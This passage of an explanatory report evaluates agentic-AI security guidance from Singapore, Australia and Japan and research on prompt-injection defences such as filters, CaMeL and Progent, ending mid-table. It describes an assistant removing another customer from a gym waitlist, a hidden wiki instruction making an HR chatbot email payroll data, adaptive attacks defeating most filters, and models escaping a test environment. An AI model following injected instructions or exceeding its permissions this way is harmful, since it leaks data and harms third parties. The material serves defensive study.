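Under IMDA's framework, the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. To make this practical, the framework divides the work among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, and product teams build, test and monitor them. Cyber security teams set the basic protections, and users follow the rules and report problems. Each agent's identity should also be linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department, so that investigators know where to start.

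PwC Singapore applied this to agents that draft sections of internal reports. The owner of each use remains accountable for it and must make sure people oversee it properly. The technical team maintains the agents, and subject specialists check a draft before anyone relies on it. Naming these roles in advance makes it harder for everyone to blame the software. If a false figure gets into a report, PwC can ask whether the specialist checked it and whether the owner had arranged a suitable review.

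Accountability is less clear outside the organisation. IMDA tells companies to settle obligations with vendors in their contracts, and to restrict an agent's use or look for an alternative if the vendor reveals too little. It also wants users to have a human contact when an agent malfunctions. The framework gives less guidance on people who never chose to deal with the agent, such as the customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list.

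IMDA's advice on skills supports the use of circuit-breakers. As agents take over basic tasks, staff may forget how to do them, and new staff may never learn. A company would then hesitate to halt a faulty agent because nobody else could do its work. IMDA therefore recommends identifying the core skills of each job and giving staff enough training and practice to keep them.

### What would have stopped the gym assistant?

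Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task, so a user who followed the Australian advice to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks could reasonably have given it to an assistant. The harm came from how the assistant did the task, which a rule about suitable tasks doesn't limit.

The measures that depend on the model would have been unreliable. If the user had asked the assistant to restate the task, it might have correctly replied that it would book a place in Thursday's class. Self-reflection could have helped if the assistant had recognised that removing another customer was unacceptable, but it might equally have concluded that the booking had succeeded. The user could have forbidden it to change other people's bookings, but few people would think of that when booking a class. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA advises enforcing approval through the system where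 possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

A circuit-breaker that counts actions would probably have missed the removal, because taking one person off a list is a single action. The user also had no backup of the gym's records.

Human approval could have worked if the request had described the actual change. Almost anyone would have said yes to "Complete the booking?", but "Remove another customer from the waiting list?" would have given the user a real chance to refuse. The assistant's software would have had to show that change and hold it until the user answered. That's difficult if the assistant works through a web page and the software can't tell which button changes someone else's place.

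The most reliable protection was on the gym's side. Its booking system could have checked every request against two rules, whoever or whatever sent it:

1. The class must be within the permitted booking period.
2. Customers can change only their own bookings and places on waiting lists.

These rules would have blocked both actions if the system had enforced them on its own server instead of relying on the web page to hide the forbidden options. They are ordinary permission checks, and they would also stop a customer who found the same flaw without AI. The gym's software supplier could add them without knowing which assistants customers use.

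The Australian Signals Directorate's advice to developers nearly covered this, but it mentioned authentication, not permissions. If the assistant was logged in as its user, it would have passed an authentication check. The booking system also needed to check what that user was allowed to change.

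## Do the recommended controls work when tested?

The agencies do not report how often each control they recommend stops an attack. Researchers have tested several of the same kinds of control, mostly against indirect prompt injection. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes. An owner needs both figures because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

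Many of the tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark (a standard set of tests) that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals. Its standard attacks are fixed, so they mostly test a defence against known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and adjusts the attack after each attempt. Criminals can do the same, so adaptive results are a better guide for an owner who has to score the likelihood of an attack.

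### Filters against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Some of the defences aim to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting harmful answers from a model. The attackers included automated search programs, a model trained to write attacks, and more than 500 people in an online competition. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

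| Defence against injection | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the outside text, or repeat the user's request after it | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model filters the text | Not directly comparable | Above 90% |
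| PIGuard | A separate model filters the text | Not directly comparable | 71% |

The attackers could revise each attack many times, so a 90 per cent success rate doesn't mean that nine in ten single attempts succeed. They also had large computing budgets, and the automated attacks on filters could use the filter's own confidence score, which a real attacker may not see. Test conditions varied between defences, so the table doesn't rank them reliably. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

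Other researchers got similar results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, who tested eight injection defences and found that adaptive attacks got past each one more than half the time.

These results make some of the likelihood scores in CSA's worked examples hard to defend. A filter might justify lowering the score from 3 to 2 if most attackers copy known attacks, but lowering it to 1 is too optimistic for any system worth a persistent attacker's effort.

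Keyword removal, which deletes suspicious words before the model reads a text, is probably weaker than a trained filter. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful and no clear attempt to override the user's request. Keyword removal would have left most of that text intact.

Checks on output did better in one study, at least for a narrow task. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that tried to make a model reveal secrets and improved its attacks over hundreds of rounds. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one defence that did not fail was ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

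This supports the distinction between checking values against rules and judging whether text looks hostile. But software can search for a password only if it has the password. The furniture shop could use such a check to keep its own access keys out of emails.

### Filters that also block useful work

A filter can also fail by blocking text that the agent needs. AgentDojo hardly tests this, because few of its documents contain the legitimate instructions that are common in real ones. For example, a checkout page may include an instruction to log in first, and an agent that ignores it can't finish the purchase.

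In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 60 tasks involving shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday chores. All the tasks contain helpful instructions from outsiders, and the agent can't plan them completely in advance. They take about seven steps on average, twice as many as in AgentDojo. The researchers combined the tasks with attacks to make 560 security tests and tried ten defences. The table shows some of the results, all with OpenAI's GPT-4o except for Meta SecAlign, which is a separate model.

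| Defence | Type | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filter | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trained model | 55% | 53% | 9% |
| Tool Filter | Removes tools that seem unnecessary at the start | 8% | 5% | 4% |
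| Progent | Permission rules for each tool call | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT | A plan with limits, plus a checker for changes | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL | A fixed plan made before reading outside data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Protect AI filter stopped almost every attack, but it also kept the agent from doing almost all of its work. PromptGuard2 let the agent work normally when there was no attack, but it responded to attacks by discarding the whole tool result, including the parts the agent needed. A company that tested PromptGuard2 only on data without attacks would have missed this problem.

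Li and colleagues used a fixed style of attack and acknowledge that it is weak against the latest models. AgentDyn is therefore better evidence of how much useful work a defence prevents than of how much security it provides.

### Models trained to resist injection

Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions in outside text. In AgentDyn, Meta SecAlign had the best balance of security and task completion of any defence. It completed 55 per cent of the tasks, compared with 10 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built from. Security improved less, with the attack success rate falling from about 12 per cent to 9 per cent. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, however, adaptive attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 96 per cent of cases.

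Anthropic's published figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, show what repetition does. Testers used adaptive attacks on it in coding environments. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, quote the results:

| Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Rate if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance |
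|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

For comparison, the last column gives the success rate calculated as if attempts were independent. It is close to the measured rate for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred, probably because some attacks fail however often the attacker tries them. An owner who relies on this calculation will therefore overestimate the risk over a long period. The measured risk is still high, and an attacker who can send a hundred emails has a much better chance of success than the single-attempt rate suggests.

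Newer models do very well against fixed attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on each of five models in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. With no added defence, none succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5 per cent succeeded against Claude Fable 5, compared with 36.1 per cent against the older GPT-4.1. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the limits of the benchmark's attacks. The tests with hidden secrets support this caution, because GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret under adaptive attack with their default safety settings on.

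An owner should therefore choose a model that resists prompt injection well, since it does nearly as much useful work as other models, but should still limit the damage if an attack succeeds.

### CaMeL, step by step

Singapore's addendum cites CaMeL, a design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The design builds on programmer Simon Willison's proposal to have one model plan and another read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parts fit together.

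Suppose Mei asks the furniture shop's agent to email the delivery date of order 1182 to the address in the customer's latest message. With CaMeL, the agent would work like this:

1. The planning model reads Mei's request, but not the customer's message. It writes a short program that fetches the message, finds the address, looks up the date and sends the email.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the message. The planning model never sees the text.
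3. A second model reads the message and extracts the address. This model has no tools, so it can't send anything.
4. The interpreter stores the address with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. These labels follow the data into later steps, as in taint tracing.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter compares the labels with the shop's policies and allows or refuses the call.

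If the customer's message contains a hidden request for the shop's customer list, the second model may try to follow it. But the program has no step that fetches the list, and the second model can't add one. CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add actions to the plan, even if neither model detects the attack.

The text can still change the data the plan uses. A hostile message could supply the wrong email address at step 3, and the agent would send the delivery date there unless a policy blocked it. CaMeL also can't detect a false summary. And if Mei asked the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains, any instructions an attacker had put in it would be part of the task.

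CaMeL fixes the possible paths before the agent reads anything risky. In Singapore's terms, it makes a level 3 agent behave more like a level 2 system, although a model writes the paths for each request and no designer checks them beforehand.

#### How many tasks it completes

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the small units of text that AI providers charge for) and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

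An independent test of CaMeL found a larger drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without its policies. They compared it with their own design, Randori, which also plans before it reads outside data.

| System | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
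|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL with policies | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 864 |

The policies stopped the last few attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. Most of the protection came from the fixed plan, because in about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool or file that the plan would never use. But the attacks didn't adapt to the plan, and an attacker who knew it would concentrate on the remaining third, where the policies matter more. The figures are rough because the test used only 16 tasks and many of the CaMeL runs under attack didn't finish.

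CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's 60 tasks because it writes its program in advance, and all of them require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. For example, if a website requires a code it has just emailed, the program may have no step for fetching it. CaMeL therefore suits routine jobs such as Mei's email much better than open-ended ones such as VibeCoder's.

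#### Later versions

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking of labels. CaMeL can miss information that a program reveals by not taking a branch, and its retry system can leak a secret a little at a time. Randori runs on software with machine-checked proofs about how labels spread, which rules out this kind of flaw. Randori completes more tasks partly because its planner can approve certain outside data in advance. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited this approval, in a task where the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a file.

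CaMeLoT adds a check before the plan runs. For example, a security team could require that its agent never disconnects a computer without approval. The software examines every path through the plan, and if one lacks the approval step, it reports that path so the model can repair the plan. This avoids running a bad plan partway before a policy stops it. Because the check simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

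Another version is for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that it kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of larger commercial models on OSWorld, a benchmark for such agents. An attacker can't add new commands to the plan but may still trick the agent into choosing the wrong path within it, for example by disguising an advertisement as an ordinary button.

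Systems with several agents need a further change. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each of three agents with CaMeL, and an injection still got one of them to email job applicants' details to an outsider. The first two agents treated the hostile text as data, but one of them included it in a message to the third, which treated the whole message as a trusted instruction. As with the furniture shop's agents, signing the message wouldn't have helped.

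Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data in separate parts of each message, and the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On a second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, ordinary CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL. The tests used no policies and only fixed attacks. The design assumes a hierarchy in which each agent takes instructions from just one other, so it doesn't yet cover agents that communicate as equals.

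### Permission limits and sandboxes

Progent is the closest tested equivalent to the agencies' advice on least privilege. A model writes permission rules for the task, and ordinary software checks every tool call against them. In its developers' tests, Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent.

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and added an adaptive attack. Over three runs, Progent lowered the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the ordinary attacks. This is encouraging, but the researchers tried only one handmade style of adaptive attack, and because it did worse than the ordinary ones, it is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could achieve.

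Progent reduced task completion much more on AgentDyn, from 52 to 25 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 60 to 13 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.5. The model had to choose permissions from a larger set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked most of the tools the agent needed. Tool Filter had a similar problem because it removed tools at the start that the agent needed later.

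These losses may not apply to limits that people set. CSA and its Australian counterpart mostly have in mind rules that an owner writes, such as Mei's $50 limit on refunds. An owner can test that rule by requesting a $51 refund and checking that the software refuses it. But the experiments do show that it is hard to choose narrow permissions when nobody knows what the agent will do next, and a person would face the same difficulty.

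There is little comparable evidence on sandboxes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues soundly that agents need isolation and permission checks outside the model because injection defences are not a firm boundary, but it doesn't measure how often isolation holds. OpenAI models got out of their test environment in July 2026, which shows that isolation can fail, but one incident can't establish a failure rate. Results for one sandbox are also a poor guide to another with different software and settings, so owners have to test their own.

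### The joint exercise and AI reviewers

Singapore, Japan and Australia tested AI agents together in July 2025 through the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI safety institutes, according to the network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led a part on cyber security. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the country contributed to both, with technical help from bodies including the Gradient Institute and CSIRO's Data61.

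In the Singapore-led part, the institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Some tasks were openly malicious, some contained an injection, and others were harmless but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a file of messages, one of which contained a password. The larger model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 per cent.

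The larger model didn't necessarily act dangerously in the other 54 per cent of cases, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, couldn't operate the tools. About 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English failed for technical reasons. The institutes ran each test once and mainly wanted to learn how to test agents.

The exercise also used few safeguards, so it provides evidence about models and testing methods but almost none about whether the agencies' controls work. The cyber security part is even less relevant to that question because it measured how well two models could solve hacking problems.

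In the exercise, the institutes told the agents to plan before each tool call and reflect on earlier ones, and the pass rates were still low. They didn't run the same agents without this instruction, so the exercise doesn't show whether self-reflection helped, made no difference or made things worse.

There is more evidence on using a second model as a reviewer. Two models judged the agents' actions, and people then judged the same actions. One model disagreed with the people in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The models were usually more lenient than the people, and they classed one request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The true disagreement may be larger, because the people could see the models' verdicts, which may have influenced them.

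An AI reviewer could still help choose which cases a person should examine first. These results give little support for letting it approve payments alone, although newer models may judge better than the ones in the exercise.

### Human approval

The benchmarks provide very little evidence about human approval, because they score agents that work alone. In AgentDyn, agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. This made the results easier to compare but removed one of the controls that Singapore, Australia and Japan all recommend.

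Having a person review blocked actions might recover some of the work that strict policies prevent. In the banking tests with GPT-5.2, CaMeL's policies reduced the number of completed runs from 32 to 18, out of 48. If each of the 14 lost runs had led to one approval request, a bank with 1,000 such tasks a day would have about 290 requests to review. The bank would get more work out of the agent, but its staff could suffer from the approval fatigue that the agencies warn about.

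None of these experiments measured approval fatigue or counted how many harmful actions reviewers let through. The joint exercise shows only that careful, unhurried reviewers can disagree. Its annotators sometimes disagreed about whether there was harm, and they had trouble agreeing whether sending personal data to a doctor was acceptable. CaMeLoT can prove that a plan contains an approval step, but not that the person will read the request.

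An organisation could test its own reviewers by adding 50 simulated harmful requests, which would do no damage if approved, to a month of real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 40, they have missed 20 per cent. That figure is a much better basis for a likelihood score than knowing only that an approval step exists.

### How strong is the evidence for each control?

The evidence is strongest where software outside the model limits what can happen, but even there it covers only some of the agencies' advice.

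| Control | Evidence that it works | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Separating instructions from data | Strong for stopping new actions in planned tasks | The design itself prevents them, and independent tests agree, but it can fail completely on open-ended tasks |
| Fixed limits on values and permissions | Strong for enforcing a correct rule | The owner can test the rule directly, but experiments with automatically written rules found large losses of useful work |
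| Output checks for known secrets | Weak but promising | One adaptive study, on a narrow task |
| Models trained to resist injection | Weak against persistent attackers | Good results with fixed attacks, much worse ones with adaptive attacks |
| Filters on incoming text | Weak against persistent attackers | Adaptive attacks beat most of them, and some block nearly all useful work |
| AI reviewers | Weak | Frequent disagreement with people |
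| Keyword removal, self-reflection, sandboxes, human approval | None that measures their effect | No direct comparison with and without the control |

A rating of "none" is a reason to test a control before relying on it. Sandboxes and human approval may work well in a particular organisation, and a sandbox at least limits damage, which self-reflection can't do. The weak rating for filters is more concerning, because researchers have tested filters thoroughly and found ways past them.

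These experiments also don't fully test the guidance, because CSA, ASD's ACSC and the Japanese bodies all tell organisations to combine several controls, and most of the experiments tested one at a time. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking filters didn't solve the problem, but a filter combined with narrow permissions and a daily spending limit could do much better than any of them alone. The guidance may also help in ways these tests don't measure, for example by leading an owner to notice that an agent has access to payroll records it never uses.

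Researchers could test the guidance itself by asking two teams to set up the same agent, giving only one team the addendum, and having the same people attack both systems. CSA could start with VibeCoder, for which it has already published a score showing how much it expects the controls to help.

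## Does a lifecycle approach fit agents that change while running or belong to a vendor?

Arranging controls by stage works best when the system an organisation assesses before release is the same one that runs afterwards, and when the organisation can act at every stage. A company that trains its own spam filter meets both conditions. The filter stays the same until the company retrains it, and the company itself collects the data, tests the filter and eventually deletes it. But an agent may change within an hour of its release, and a company that rents one from a vendor has no access to much of the system.

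### An approved chatbot and an edited wiki page

In their October 2025 discussion paper, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) and FAR.AI give the example of a chatbot that answers employees' HR questions from the company wiki. An attacker edits a page called "Laptop Setup" and hides an instruction to email last month's payroll file to an outside address when asked about payroll. Later, an employee asks how to check a payslip from a laptop. The chatbot finds the page and sends the file using a legitimate email tool and valid credentials, so no firewall reacts.

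Suppose the company tested the chatbot in January, the attacker edited the page in March, and nobody changed the model, software or permissions in between. The January tests couldn't have included the attacker's instruction, but they could have shown that a chatbot meant for answering questions was able to read the payroll file and email strangers.

It therefore helps to separate changes in what an agent is likely to do from changes in what it is able to do:

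| What changes after approval | Example | Effect on what the agent is able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and documents | The chatbot saves a false rule, or someone edits a page | None |
| The model | The vendor switches to a newer version | Usually none, though a more capable model may find a way around a limit |
| The tools | A connected server offers a new one | Grows, unless the software refuses unapproved tools |
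| Sub-agents | The chatbot creates a helper to read attachments | Grows if the helper gets access that the chatbot lacks |

Any of these changes can make the January test results unreliable. Memory is the hardest to keep up with because ordinary use changes it. If 400 employees each ask two questions a day and the chatbot saves a note after one question in ten, its memory changes 80 times a day. CSA and FAR.AI point out that an agent working in a loop takes in untrusted text in every round, so injected instructions can accumulate. In a group of agents, the instructions can also spread through the messages agents send each other.

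Model updates are less frequent but affect every answer at once. CSA and FAR.AI warn that a security assessment can become obsolete within days, because models and the software around them change faster than certification cycles. If a full assessment takes three weeks and the vendor updates the model every two weeks, the vendor will replace the version being tested before the assessment ends.

Owners also change agents deliberately. In a survey of government agencies and enterprises, CSA and FAR.AI found that many agents start with read-only access and gradually receive narrow permissions to make changes. The HR chatbot might answer questions about leave, then draft leave requests, and later submit them. Each step is small, so the company should compare the chatbot with the version it originally approved as well as with last month's. CSA and FAR.AI mention a proposal by Engin and Hand to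 track an agent's authority, autonomy and accountability continuously, so that an organisation can adjust oversight before the agent crosses a threshold.

### Permission checks, monitoring and repeated assessment

The agencies' guidance already partly accounts for agents that change while running. Singapore and Australia recommend checking permissions at every request, and Japan's AI Safety Institute wants continuous observation of agents. Singapore's CSA also tells owners to assess AI systems more often than conventional software.

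Permission checks are the best protection against changes in an agent's memory because they don't depend on what the agent has read. If the company's mail software blocks payroll files from being sent outside the company, the agent can't email them out even if it has read the edited wiki page. The check also still works after a model update. It protects against new tools only if the software blocks every unapproved tool, and against sub-agents only if the same limits apply to them.

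Monitoring has to catch harmful actions that the permissions allow. However, CSA and FAR.AI say investigators may be unable to replay an attack or prove that a fix works, because an agent's responses vary and depend partly on earlier context. Suppose the payroll attack succeeds one time in five. The company installs a filter, repeats the attack ten times and sees no leak. A filter that did nothing would still have an 11 per cent chance of producing ten clean runs (0.8¹⁰). Thirty clean runs would be much better evidence, because that chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. For a fair replay, the company also needs a copy of the chatbot's memory from the time of the attack.

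CSA and FAR.AI go further and say it is almost impossible to tell whether an agent is acting on its own or under an attacker's influence. This matters more for an ambiguous action, such as sending a manager a list of absent employees, than for the payroll leak, because a file of salaries going to an unknown address needs investigating whatever the cause.

Repeated assessment suits changes that a company knows about in advance, such as a new tool, a new data source or an announced model update, because the company can repeat the relevant tests each time. A fixed timetable is less useful by itself. A company that reviews its chatbot every January could miss a tool added in February for eleven months.

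### Why conventional controls are "necessary but not sufficient"

In their discussion paper, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) and FAR.AI note that no measure guarantees a model will resist prompt injection. They conclude that security policy must accept that attackers may hijack an agent that reads untrusted data, so conventional security controls elsewhere in the system have to limit the harm.

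Those measures may still not be enough, because an agent can do harm without breaking any of them, as the HR chatbot did. CSA and FAR.AI add that traditional security models usually assume central control and predictable failures. But control over an agent is spread across its orchestration software, its tools and its users' goals, and sometimes across several companies.

There is a strong case that conventional controls are necessary, and the later tests with adaptive attackers support it. The claim that they are not sufficient is less convincing in the payroll example, because least privilege is a conventional control and would have prevented the leak if the company had applied it to the chatbot. That claim fits better where the agent needs both dangerous permissions, for instance to email payslips to former employees.

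CSA and FAR.AI also overstate when they write that no formal guarantees exist against attacks such as prompt injection. CaMeL, which came out before their paper, guarantees that untrusted text cannot add actions to an agent's plan, though it doesn't make the model itself resistant to such attacks.

The discussion paper ends with a list of open problems. Governments and developers have since made some progress on each:

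| Open problem | What CSA and FAR.AI propose | Progress since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and delegation | Standard protocols and a secure reference design | Singapore and Australia recommend a separate identity for each agent |
| Observability | Reproducible tests and better standards for logs | The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documents a common way to pass trace references |
| Containment and recovery | Shutdown playbooks, automatic rollback and a live measure of "agency risk" | A Japanese framework assesses whether a provider can stop only the affected parts |
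| Responsibility for failures | A division of duties like the one in cloud computing | Singapore's media regulator divides duties inside an organisation and leaves vendors' duties to contracts |

The proposed measure of agency risk would estimate, while an agent runs, how likely it is to take a manipulated or misaligned action and how far the damage could spread. This would be more useful for a changing agent than a risk score assigned before release. But it would have the same weakness as CSA's risk scores unless someone tested the estimates against real attacks.

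CSA and FAR.AI also complain that organisations face too many recommendations and too few step-by-step instructions. Their survey lists 20 frameworks and guides under seven headings, and the agencies have published several more since.

### Retiring an agent

Digital Watch reported in *Singapore launches comprehensive guidelines to secure AI systems* that the 2024 guidelines run from planning to end of life. The 2026 addendum has no end-of-life stage. Owners can still follow the 2024 advice on disposal, but it covers only data and models.

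The gap could soon affect many organisations. CSA and FAR.AI cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40 per cent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. A cancelled agent that still has working credentials is an attractive target for attackers because nobody is likely to be monitoring it.

To retire the HR chatbot, the company would have to do roughly the following:

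1. Turn off its triggers, so that an arriving email or a scheduled task can't start it again.
2. List its credentials and cancel each one at the service that accepts it. Deleting the chatbot's own account may leave a separate key to the payroll system working.
3. Withdraw delegated access. This includes permissions that employees gave the chatbot, access it passed to sub-agents, and any rule telling other agents to accept its requests.
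4. Save the logs that an investigator might need, then delete the memory, including copies in backups and at the vendor.
5. Try the old credentials and check that every service refuses them.

Delegated access is easy to overlook because it may not appear in the chatbot's settings. If 300 employees each allowed the chatbot to read their calendars, the calendar service may hold 300 separate permissions, and cancelling the subscription with the vendor won't necessarily remove them.

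If a new agent takes over the work, copying the old agent's entire memory means it doesn't have to learn employees' preferences from scratch, but could also transfer a false rule that an attacker planted a year earlier. The company could copy only the kinds of entry it can check, such as each employee's preferred language.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends running agents in isolated, temporary environments and destroying them when the task ends. An attacker who compromises such an agent doesn't gain a lasting foothold. The coalition also advises organisations to stop relying on static credentials. A credential that expires after ten minutes mostly accomplishes step 2, even if the company forgets to do it.

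Agents that run in temporary environments still need an end-of-life stage. Anything an agent remembers between tasks has to be stored outside the environment, and the permissions that employees granted may outlast any single environment. But a company that destroys the environment after every task practises part of the retirement procedure each time.

### An agent that belongs to a vendor

Organisations have good reasons to rent agents. CSA and FAR.AI cite an MIT report in which 67 per cent of generative AI purchases from vendors succeeded, compared with 33 per cent of in-house projects. These figures cover generative AI in general, not just agents. Few companies can train their own models, and many already use business software with agents built in.

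Several companies then share responsibility for security. In CSA and FAR.AI's example, one company builds the model and must keep poisoned data out of it. Another provides the software for building and running agents and must protect that infrastructure. The company that uses the agent controls what data the agent reads and what actions it may take, but none of the three can guarantee the security of the whole system.

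CSA acknowledged this difficulty in the draft addendum. According to CrowdStrike's response, the draft said that detailed taint tracing and internal threat modelling might be impractical for software that a vendor runs as an online service. It suggested that customers use the framework to ask vendors better questions, adopt red-teaming, and escalate the residual risk for formal acceptance. CSA and FAR.AI also advise that contracts cover audit trails, human oversight, accountability while the agent runs, and liability. They recommend that buyers assess the vendor's workflows and require the vendor to disclose the agent's autonomy level and controls.

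They divide controls into those an organisation can enforce itself, those it must delegate, and those it can only verify through audits or red-teaming. If the company rents its HR chatbot, it can deny the chatbot access to payroll files. It has to rely on the vendor to keep other customers out of its data, but it can ask for an independent audit of that separation. It can test for prompt injection itself by planting a harmless instruction on a test page, preferably with the vendor's permission.

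A company that red-teams a vendor's chatbot from outside can see whether a test file leaves its network, but it may not be able to find out why the chatbot sent the file or which filter failed. The test result also goes out of date when the vendor changes the model. A contract could require the vendor to give 14 days' notice of such a change and provide a test version during that time. A large bank might get that clause, but a firm with 20 employees probably has to choose a vendor whose standard terms already include it.

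Formal acceptance means that someone with the authority agrees to run the agent despite the residual risk. This makes a named person responsible but doesn't make the agent safer. Suppose the vendor won't share its test results, so the company can say only that a payroll leak scores between 10 and 20 on CSA's scale. A director who sees only the 10 doesn't know how high the score could be. Removing the chatbot's access to payroll would lower both figures without any help from the vendor. The company should also give the acceptance an expiry date and review it after each major update.

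#### Who is responsible for a hijacked agent?

The shared responsibility model in cloud computing is a useful start. The provider typically protects its buildings and machines, and the customer protects its own accounts and data. Responsibility for prompt injection is harder to divide. In a rented version of the HR chatbot, the hostile text came from the customer's wiki, the vendor's model followed it, and the customer's permissions allowed the file to be sent out. Each side could reasonably blame the other, so the contract should assign specific duties. For instance, the vendor could be liable if its software ignored a block on outside email, and the customer if it never turned the block on.

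CSA and FAR.AI list roles for twelve groups, from model developers to policymakers. They propose, among other things, that regulators impose legal obligations such as audit trails and human oversight of high-risk systems, with penalties for harmful autonomous actions. This is striking because CSA had opened the consultation on a purely voluntary addendum just a day earlier. A legal duty to provide audit trails would particularly help small customers, who can't negotiate one themselves.

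### What businesses asked CSA to change

Two responses from the end of December 2025 show what businesses thought the draft lacked. In one, *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation Feedback* (2025), the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG), which represents nearly 650 companies, welcomed the confirmation that the addendum was not mandatory. The chamber has an interest in light requirements because its members would pay for any extra controls.

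The chamber's main concern was taint tracing. It asked how companies should identify tainted data without building expensive new systems, and how important tracing was compared with other controls. These are fair questions, because the draft asked owners for something even specialists find difficult with a highly autonomous agent.

AmChamSG suggested using existing data classification or trust frameworks to mark which data a company trusts. This would save work but could mislead an owner. Classification labels usually record how confidential a document is, while taint tracing depends on who could have changed it. The laptop page might have been labelled "internal" and still contained an attacker's text. A company reusing its labels would have to add information about who can edit each source.

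The chamber also asked what counts as "adequate" human oversight when agents act quickly and their decisions may be irreversible. As one way to keep measuring the risks, it proposed periodic penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system, especially after a new version. It wanted CSA to refer to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. For personal data, it suggested guidance on aligning the addendum's advice with existing cyber trust certifications instead of new requirements for agents.

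CrowdStrike concentrated more on vendors. It asked for a short checklist of what customers should expect from providers of agents, and for examples showing which controls fall mainly on the vendor and which on the customer. It named four controls that needed such examples. For the HR chatbot, the division might look like this:

| Control | Vendor's part | Customer's part |
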